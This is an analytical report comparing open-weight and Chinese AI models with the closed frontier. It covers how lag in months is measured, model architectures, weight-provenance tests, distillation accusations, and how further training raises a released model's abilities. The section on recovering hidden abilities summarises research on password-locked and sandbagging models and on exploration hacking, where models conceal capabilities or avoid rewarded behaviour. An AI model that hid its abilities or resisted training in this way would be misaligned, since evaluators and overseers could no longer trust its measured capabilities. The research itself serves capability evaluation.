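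CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, those that scored higher than any earlier model from that country. The time between the two lines at a given score is a typical lag, and in May it was also roughly eight months. One unusually good or bad release affects a trend line less than it affects a single match. But a straight line assumes steady progress, and its slope depends on where it starts. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI started both lines at OpenAI's o1, the first frontier reasoning model.

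Raschka applies the look-back to each release, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The earlier Kimi K3 had a lag of 95 days.

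Even here, the lag depends on the choice of release date. Counting to 23 October, when K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's paid service, would cut it to 52 days. October is the better date for judging what Moonshot can build, and November for judging what a criminal can download.

### Why the lag changes from day to day

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. Because an open-weight model's score stays fixed after release, the open-weight frontier's lag grows by a day for each day without a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly at the next strong release.

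Kimi K3 shows how large the swings can be. It was 95 days behind in late July. If nobody had released a better open-weight model in the meantime, the lag would have reached about 195 days on 3 November and fallen to 64 the next day. An analyst writing on 3 November could have reported that open models were more than six months behind, and one writing two days later could have reported two months. (Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so the actual peak may have been lower.)

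The lag grows between open-weight releases, so its average over time is higher than the lag on release days. If a better open-weight model appears every 100 days and each one is 80 days behind when it comes out, the lag climbs from 80 days to 180, then drops back to 80. It averages 130 days, or a little over four months, so estimates of 80 days and 130 days may describe the same series of releases.

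A new closed model can widen the score gap without changing the lag. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. An even better closed model would have widened that gap at once, but K3.1 Pro would have stayed 93 days behind, because Fable 5.1 would still have been the first closed model to match its score.

### Epoch's index and the treatment of ties

Epoch AI has published the longest series of lag estimates, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index also builds on item response theory, estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. CAISI instead estimates the difficulty of individual tasks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, B's results link A to C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores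 about 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

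The phrase "significantly better" greatly affects the measured lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Those scores alone would put K2.6 at least five months behind, but the two-point difference could easily be noise, because both scores are estimates from a limited set of benchmarks and the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159.

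Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the index for each sample. It counts the open model as caught up if that model ranks higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors the open model. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

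Raschka and Epoch also measure the lag from different dates when an open-weight model ties a closed one. For example, if a closed model scores 100 on day 0, a better closed model scores 110 on day 100, and an open-weight model scores 100 on day 150, Raschka's method gives a lag of 150 days, because it counts from the day a closed model first reached 100. Epoch's method gives 50 days, because it counts from the day a closed model first scored above 100.

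Two estimates give different lags for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI found no gap for several weeks. It rated Llama on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model on the index until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

That October estimate put the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at about three months. The calculated figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's May 2026 estimate of four months is well inside that interval, and Epoch had changed its averaging method in the meantime, so the two estimates are weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

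Comparing the gaps in points is no more reliable. Epoch reported an average gap of 7 points in October and 8 in May, but scores on the index shift when new results are added. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October data and 147 in the May data, although the model had not changed.

### The estimates side by side

Mozilla measured lag with a different kind of data, from METR, a research group that measures the tasks AI models can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also found that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open ones can.

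In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) looked at 18 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag across them had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with older closed models on hacking in July 2026 and reported lags of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months. Barry, writing for Epoch in October 2026, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a hacking version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of visual reasoning, in which models interpreted 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test.

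| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Who was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | Open and closed | 3 months on average since 2023 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five domains | China (V4 Pro) and US | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | Open and closed | 4 months on average; 6 by the stricter rule |
| June 2026 | Dborin | 18 benchmarks | Open and closed | Just under 5 months on average |
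| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | China (GLM-5.2) and US | About 6 months, from release dates |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | China (GLM-5.2) and US | About 4 months, from release dates |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | Open and closed | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | Open and closed | About 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture photographs | Open and closed | About 7 months |
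| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | Open and closed | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | Open (K3.1 Pro) and closed | 64 days at release; 93 on 3 December |

Most of the 2026 figures for the lag in general ability fall between three and six months. The highest is CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro. Epoch's figure, published the same month, was four months, and the difference looks like a serious disagreement about how close China had come.

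The two groups largely agreed about the size of the gap in ability. Epoch AI described its average gap of 8 points as similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI placed V4 Pro near GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best American model in its comparison. They disagreed mostly about how to convert that gap into months. CAISI counted back to GPT-5's release. Epoch let open models tie with somewhat stronger closed ones and counted the lag only from when the best closed models were clearly ahead. Using Epoch's stricter rule halves the difference between the two estimates.

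### The choice of tests

Differences between the tests explain some of what remains. Several groups measured the same V4 Pro weights. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months. UK AISI found that V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on 70 short hacking tasks. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when new. That implies a lag of more than seven months, close to CAISI's figure. V4 Pro's lag could therefore be three to about eight months, depending on the test.

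The measured lag tends to be longer on private tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models do worse on them than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The ECI relies on public results, so Epoch expects its estimate of the lag to be somewhat too low. CAISI's overall score for V4 Pro included two non-public benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and the model was far behind GPT-5.5 on both. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it alone carried that domain's fifth of the total weight. CAISI left it out of the results for GLM-5.2, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in the lag from eight months to six was real progress.

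*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Old tests become too easy to separate strong models, as MMLU-Pro did, and on a very new test open and closed models may both score close to zero. Item response theory helps by giving little credit for easy tasks, but it can't recover a difference if none of the tasks were hard enough to reveal it.

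Dborin's analysis shows how one index can mislead. On the main Artificial Analysis index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026, the date in his title. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat, which suggested that open models would not catch up, and he noted that much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He used a different index from the same company, so his result doesn't test the forecast exactly, but open models had clearly not caught up on that index.

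### The choice of domain

A model's lag can also vary widely between skills, which an overall figure doesn't show. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but UK AISI and CAISI had just found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in hacking. A government that used the general lag to plan its cyber defences would have overestimated K3's hacking ability.

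The lag is not always longest in hacking, though. Judging by the release dates of the models CAISI found closest to it, GLM-5.2 was nearer the frontier in hacking than overall. Its closest match in hacking was Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, while its closest match overall was released in December 2025. CAISI fitted separate models to the two sets of scores, so points on one chart can't be compared with points on the other, but the release dates can.

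Estimates of the lag in hacking also vary with the kind of task. On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, at every difficulty level from beginner to expert. On the long simulated attacks, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The short tasks are limited too, because only 8 of the 70 are at expert level, where differences between the strongest models are most likely to appear.

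Epoch AI built the first version of its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. UK AISI's short tasks also cover reverse engineering, websites and cryptography. UK AISI estimated a lag of 4–7 months in July, and Epoch estimated 6–7 months in October, but the increase may reflect the different tests more than any slowdown among open models. UK AISI's own estimates fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, which is better evidence of a trend because the institute used similar tests throughout.

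### Open against closed, or China against the United States

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while most of the other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Amazon's Ergo counts as an American model in the first comparison and as an open-weight model in the second. Chinese models available only through a service count towards China's frontier but not towards the open-weight frontier.

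The choice of groups explains little of the difference between CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch AI's estimate of four months. In the spring of 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index and was also ahead of Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed model from Alibaba. The best closed models were all American, so either comparison would have set K2.6 against the same rivals.

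The difference between the open-weight lag and China's lag matters much more for earlier years. Epoch AI's three-month average goes back to January 2023 and includes the period in 2024 when Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the closed frontier. Llama was developed by Meta, an American company, so using the three-month figure to estimate China's lag over those years would count Meta's work as China's.

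### What a month is worth

Even a well-measured lag can misrepresent the gap in ability, because the pace of progress varies. On the ECI, the closed frontier took more than eight months to rise 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. By November 2026, less than seven months after GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which is about 16 points higher than GPT-5.5. Revisions to the index make the comparison approximate, but at the faster pace an 8-point rise takes only three or four months. If open-weight models had stayed exactly four months behind, the gap in ability would have roughly doubled.

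UK AISI gives a related warning about hacking. GLM-5.2's lag was put at four months because it matched closed models from February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. GLM-5.2's result is weak evidence that open models would match those jumps in another four months. A lag measures how long ago closed models were at the open model's level, and open models may take longer to catch up next time.

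### Both sides are public models

All of these estimates compare models that developers chose to show to outsiders. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the gap to be too low because the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Open-weight developers also have working models before they publish them, so the lag between releases can overstate or understate the real gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is the time between Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's release of the weights. To measure how far Moonshot was behind Anthropic, an analyst would need to know when each company first had a model at that level, and can't work out either date from test scores.

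## What the architecture and origin of the weights show

Test scores, and the lags calculated from them, show what level a developer has reached, but not how it got there or whether it could go further without help. The published files offer some evidence on both points, because outsiders can see the model's design and can sometimes tell from the weights whether one model was derived from another.

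### What the files disclose

A release normally includes the weights, stored in named blocks, and a short configuration file with the settings needed to run them. Most developers also publish a technical report. Anyone can check the report's description of the design against the files, but they can't check its account of the training this way.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. Each of its 61 layers contains 384 small subnetworks, called experts, and uses six of them for each token, plus a separate expert that runs for every token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes.

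A downloader can verify the total with simple arithmetic. Each expert consists of three grids of weights measuring 7,168 by 3,072, so it holds

3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66 million weights.

The model has 384 × 61 = 23,424 of these experts, which together contain about 1.55 trillion weights, nearly the whole model. The seven experts that run in each layer account for about 28 billion of the 49 billion active parameters, and attention accounts for much of the rest.

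The same figures show how DeepSeek got from V3, with 671 billion parameters, to V4 Pro. According to an outside technical page on *DeepSeek-V4*, the number of layers and their width did not change. DeepSeek used 1.5 times as many experts and made each one 1.5 times as wide, which multiplies the expert weights by 2.25 and explains nearly all of the growth. A rival can see from this that DeepSeek enlarged a design it already trusted.

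V4 Pro did change the design of attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the ordinary design, the model keeps a record of every earlier token and reads all of them for each new one, so long texts are slow to process and use a lot of memory. V4 Pro alternates between two kinds of attention that need less computation and memory. One merges the records of every four tokens and reads only the 1,024 most relevant merged records. The other merges the records of every 128 tokens and reads all the merged records. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind reads 1,024 of 250,000 merged records, and the second reads about 7,800. At that length, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much attention memory as its predecessor, V3.2.

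This suggests that DeepSeek was preparing for agents, which build up very long records of their own work. But the stated context length is only an upper limit. In DeepSeek's own retrieval test, V4 Pro's performance was steady up to about 128,000 tokens and then visibly declined.

The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives comparable figures for a larger model.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
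|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts per layer (chosen per token) | 384 (6) | 896 (16) |
| Attention | Two kinds of compressed attention | 69 layers with a fixed-size memory, 24 with a growing one |
| Context length | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Precision of expert weights | 4 bits | 4 bits |

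Before Moonshot published these details, one outside estimate put K3's active parameters at 50 billion, less than half the real number. For closed models, outsiders usually have only such estimates.

### Hints about hardware

Numerical precision gives a clue to the chips a developer has in mind. DeepSeek stores V4's experts at 4 bits, which saves memory but doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek notes that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently, so the format partly anticipates hardware that does not exist yet.

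DeepSeek also reports that its method for spreading experts across many chips worked on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips and ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. The code it released for the method is written for Nvidia chips. A rival can conclude that DeepSeek has prepared to run V4 on Huawei hardware, but not that it trained V4 there.

Moonshot's model card has a similar clue in its footnotes. Moonshot ran some tests on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, instead of the H100s that the official set-up calls for. The footnotes don't show which chips Moonshot used to train K3, and the weights contain no record of them.

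### What the files leave out

The largest omission is the training data. DeepSeek reports training V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens and names broad categories, such as code, mathematics, web pages and long documents, but does not list the sources. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published its method for collecting K3's training data but not the datasets.

Another gap is training environments, the simulated computers and tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report describes how its system runs hundreds of thousands of them at once, but gives much less detail about the tasks. Someone who copied the system would still have to write or buy enough good tasks.

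The finished weights also do not record failed attempts. DeepSeek says that V4's training was unstable, with sudden jumps in the error rate, and that going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. It found two fixes that worked, though it does not fully understand why. Its account of the problem does not include the number of failed runs. Estimates of training compute based on parameters and tokens cover only the successful run, so they can make a model look easier to build than it was.

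Finally, the V4 release leaves out the specialist models that DeepSeek used to train it. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained V4 to reproduce the outputs of more than ten of them. Outside research notes on *Kimi K3* describe a similar process with nine specialists. Downloaders get only the combined model, and a specialist may have outperformed it in its own field.

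### A small model can preview a larger one

A developer's smaller release sometimes reveals more about its plans than its flagship does. Z.ai released two models in August 2026. The stronger coding model, GLM-5.3, used the same base model as GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, so the release revealed nothing new about how Z.ai pre-trains a model.

TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the release of GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 August, after Z.ai had tested the model anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, and uses 18 billion of them for each token. Its new attention design combines a fixed-size running memory of the text with a search for the most relevant earlier passages. This cuts attention computation to about a third of GLM-5.3's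 and attention memory to less than a quarter.

Z.ai confirms on its page for *GLM-5.3-Flash* that it is "now scaling this recipe to larger models" and that the lessons are shaping its next frontier model. The recipe also includes a new training corpus of 30 trillion tokens of text and images. A rival could reasonably expect Z.ai's next flagship to handle images and to be much cheaper to run on long tasks.

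DeepSeek's history supports this kind of forecast. The method V4 uses to select relevant records first appeared in V3.2, so studying V3.2 would have revealed part of V4's design. But a design that works in a small model may fail in a large one. DeepSeek found that an earlier way of widening the connections between layers often became unstable with many layers, and V4 needed a modified version. Z.ai's page also gives no size, date or score for the larger model.

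Z.ai also says on the page that it served all of Ox Alpha's traffic on Chinese chips, at a cost per token comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips. If so, China can run a strong model cheaply on its own hardware. The claim does not cover training, which is a different task.

Published designs spread quickly. Flash uses the modified layer connections found in DeepSeek V4. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes a test of Kimi Delta Attention, the fixed-size memory used in most of K3's layers. The developer tried it in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, in place of a similar design used in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points and MMLU-Pro scores by 5, so the developer adopted it. This is useful evidence about Moonshot's research ability because it comes from outsiders and doesn't depend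 on K3's own scores. It also shows how soon Moonshot's competitors could benefit from the idea.

### Detecting weights taken from another model

A developer can download someone else's weights, train them further and release the result as its own, which licences often allow. A rival would be wrong to credit that developer with the whole achievement.

Statistical tests can detect such copying because training starts from random numbers. Two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a descendant still resembles its parent. The simplest test puts each model's weights in one long list and calculates

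similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two lists. The result is close to 1 for a lightly retrained copy and close to 0 for unrelated models.

Someone trying to hide the copying can defeat this test by reordering the units inside a layer and moving their connections to the next layer with them. This puts the weights in different places without changing the model's answers. Better tests therefore compare properties that don't depend on order. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values, which measure how strongly a grid of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. These values separate models with independent origins from models in the same series. To distinguish models that share a base model, the method also compares the directions themselves.

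Researchers check these tests on models whose ancestry they know. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven tests on 52 pairs of small networks, 30 related and 22 unrelated. The descendants were made by retraining a network, adding noise, deleting 30% of its weights or storing them at lower precision. The paper also compared Llama 2 with three known derivatives and with seven models of the same design that were trained separately. It counted distilled models as unrelated because a model that learns from another's outputs inherits none of its weights, which means that even a perfect descent test would miss distillation.

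The original developer's training records can provide stronger proof. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests based on the order in which the original model saw its training texts. A model trained independently should show no trace of that order. Few developers want to publish their training data, but they can run the tests themselves or disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

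### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

The two models differ in size and design, so their weights could not be compared directly. The author instead measured the spread (standard deviation) of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last. Zhang (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between the two profiles, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The post also pointed to a leftover notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

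The next day, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab also called the model the first large one built entirely on Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei explained the copyright notice by saying it had used open-source code in line with the relevant rules. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

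The evidence for copying is suggestive but weak. The test reduces millions of weights to one number per layer, and two such profiles can correlate strongly without any copying. If the spread tends to grow with depth in many models, the profiles of two unrelated models will match closely. The author compared several other model families, but too few to show how often unrelated models would reach 0.927. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen code, which is different from reusing Qwen weights. Huawei could have strengthened its denial by publishing saved versions from early in Pangu's training, since a model trained from scratch starts with random weights.

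Whether Huawei trained Pangu from scratch matters most for judging its chips. If it did, the model shows that Ascend hardware can support a full training run of that size. If Huawei started from Alibaba's Qwen, Alibaba had already done much of the training, and Pangu is evidence only that Ascend chips can handle the later part.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a routine technique, and DeepSeek used it to combine its own specialist models into V4. DeepSeek had full access to those models, so V4 could learn from the probability they gave to every possible next token. A company distilling a rival's closed model usually gets only the text of its answers.

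In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities, as Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* recounts. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a broader accusation in a memo to federal agencies. He blamed actors based mostly in China and described the use of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

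On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). In the same week, however, he praised "legitimate" distillation for producing smaller, more efficient models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

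Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce said in a statement that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

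The timing argument has some force in K3's case. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June, and K3 was on sale by 16 July, so Fable's answers probably came too late to have much effect on K3's base model. Moonshot could still have used them in post-training, and could have used answers from older Claude models earlier.

The numbers in Anthropic's accusation are also hard to interpret. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. But a small amount of the right data can matter a lot in post-training, as it did with R1's few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Anthropic could tell from its logs how much text the accounts collected, but not how much that text improved the models.

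The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation that it was trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's filters block Claude's most advanced answers about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have few such answers to learn from. Moonshot's tests show that the filters affect ordinary customers. On its internal coding benchmark, 13 of 80 tasks triggered Fable 5's fallback and one was refused.

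K3's weakness could have other causes, such as less training on hacking tasks. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has improved quickly in this area. It reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. If Claude's filters keep such skills out of its answers, Z.ai must have got most of that improvement elsewhere. This doesn't clear Moonshot, but it weakens the idea that Chinese developers depend on Claude for their hardest skills.

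Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that distillation is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. He points out that nobody can distill reinforcement-learning environments, the infrastructure to run them or the methods for combining them. He thinks faster releases, a narrower focus on valuable skills such as coding, and Z.ai's skill and efficiency matter more. But he notes that researchers have found simple ways to extract the hidden reasoning of frontier models, and that Chinese laboratories could use them at scale. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance, according to Axios. His doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people thought its Chinese rivals were merely copying.

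### Could the developer advance without a model to copy?

Distillation affects the forecast of how Moonshot would do if American companies cut off its access to their models or if it caught up with them, but not the lower bound from testing.

If K3's ability came mostly from Claude's answers, Moonshot could follow Anthropic easily but would struggle to overtake it. Anthropic could slow Moonshot down by blocking its accounts. Moonshot also could not copy models that Anthropic kept to itself or offered to only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A short lag behind Anthropic would then reveal little about Moonshot's ability to make its own discoveries.

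If distillation only gave Moonshot a head start, the company would need some more time and money without access to Claude. A model that has learned the basics from Claude can improve through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and can become better than Claude at them. Blocking distillation would make little difference if it had contributed little to Moonshot's models.

The designs of V4 and K3 are strong evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot can pre-train large models on their own. Claude's answers don't reveal how Anthropic built its attention layers or kept a very large training run stable, so both companies had to solve those problems themselves or learn from published research. The AliceAI experiment also found that Moonshot's attention design was better than an existing alternative. The designs are weaker evidence about post-training, where copied answers would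 help most.

Even a developer that has never distilled another company's model may depend on other companies. Lambert reports that American data companies are selling training environments to Chinese laboratories, possibly including many environments that American laboratories also use. He is unsure how large this trade is. A laboratory that relied on it could lose an important source of training tasks if the sales stopped.

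## How much further training can raise a released model

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, made by giving the same base model more post-training. By Z.ai's measurements, scores on several difficult coding and hacking tests had more than doubled. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held the new weights back for two weeks to test its safety controls. CAISI's scores were still accurate for GLM-5.2 after five weeks but were a poor guide to what someone could build from it.

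A tester trying to find the most a set of weights can do (E, in the terms of the first section) can raise the measured score in three ways. The first is to use better prompts, better tools and extra attempts, which leaves the weights unchanged. The second is light fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights with a small number of worked examples, sometimes only one. The third is large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on a wide variety of tasks. This takes far more computing power and preparation. Prompting and light fine-tuning mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while reinforcement learning may also add new ones.

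### Prompts, tools and extra attempts

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, ran several open-weight models in its own agent software and compared the results with the developers' figures. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public software test, while Moonshot had reported 73.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GLM-5 scored higher in Cursor's software (59.6%) than in Z.ai's own test (56.2%). An outsider can therefore sometimes get a higher score from a model than its developer reported, without any training, though the two scores differed from the developers' figures by only three to eight points.

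Extra attempts can reveal abilities that a model shows only rarely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of using more computing power on each question with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Asking many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its score on a multiple-choice biology test. On professional-level hacking puzzles, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Such a result reflects an ability in the weights, but that ability is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt and tolerate many failed ones.

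### Recovering a hidden ability

A model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without using the password.

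On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. Recovery was less complete when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well. When the researchers had only poor examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often recovered most of the performance.

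Later researchers have looked for cheaper methods. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but that steering, which alters a model's internal values while it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) partly overturns that result. It found that steering at better-chosen points in the model matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models and recovered programming ability in three. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method and a strong one. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines a case in which reinforcement learning fails because the model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward.

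These experiments were easier than real-world testing because the researchers knew that each model had a hidden ability and had GPT-4 or an answer key to supply good examples. An American agency testing a Chinese model is in a fairly similar position if a stronger American model can write the examples. But nobody has a stronger model to write examples for the world's best model, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people or models supplying the examples.

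### What Z.ai got from the same base model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3. The table's figures come from Z.ai's documentation and model card, and from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an outside account of the release.

| Test | What it covers | Tested by | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Hard command-line tasks (%) | Z.ai | 4.6 | 28.3 |
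| Z.ai Code Bench | Z.ai's private coding test (%) | Z.ai | 23.4 | 34.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering (%) | Z.ai | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym | Finding flaws in source code (%) | Z.ai | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitGym | Attacks completed in two hours, out of 869 | Z.ai | 29 | 105 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work (rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1508 | 1769 |
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | Artificial Analysis | 53 | 60 |

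The largest gains are in Z.ai's own tests, and Z.ai had an interest in showing a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. It could have exaggerated the improvement by testing the old model badly, but there is some evidence that it didn't. Z.ai reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, which is higher than the 21.4% CAISI reported. Outside testers also found GLM-5.3 clearly better. There are the two Artificial Analysis results, and KrASIA reports that when the company Proximal ran FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth.

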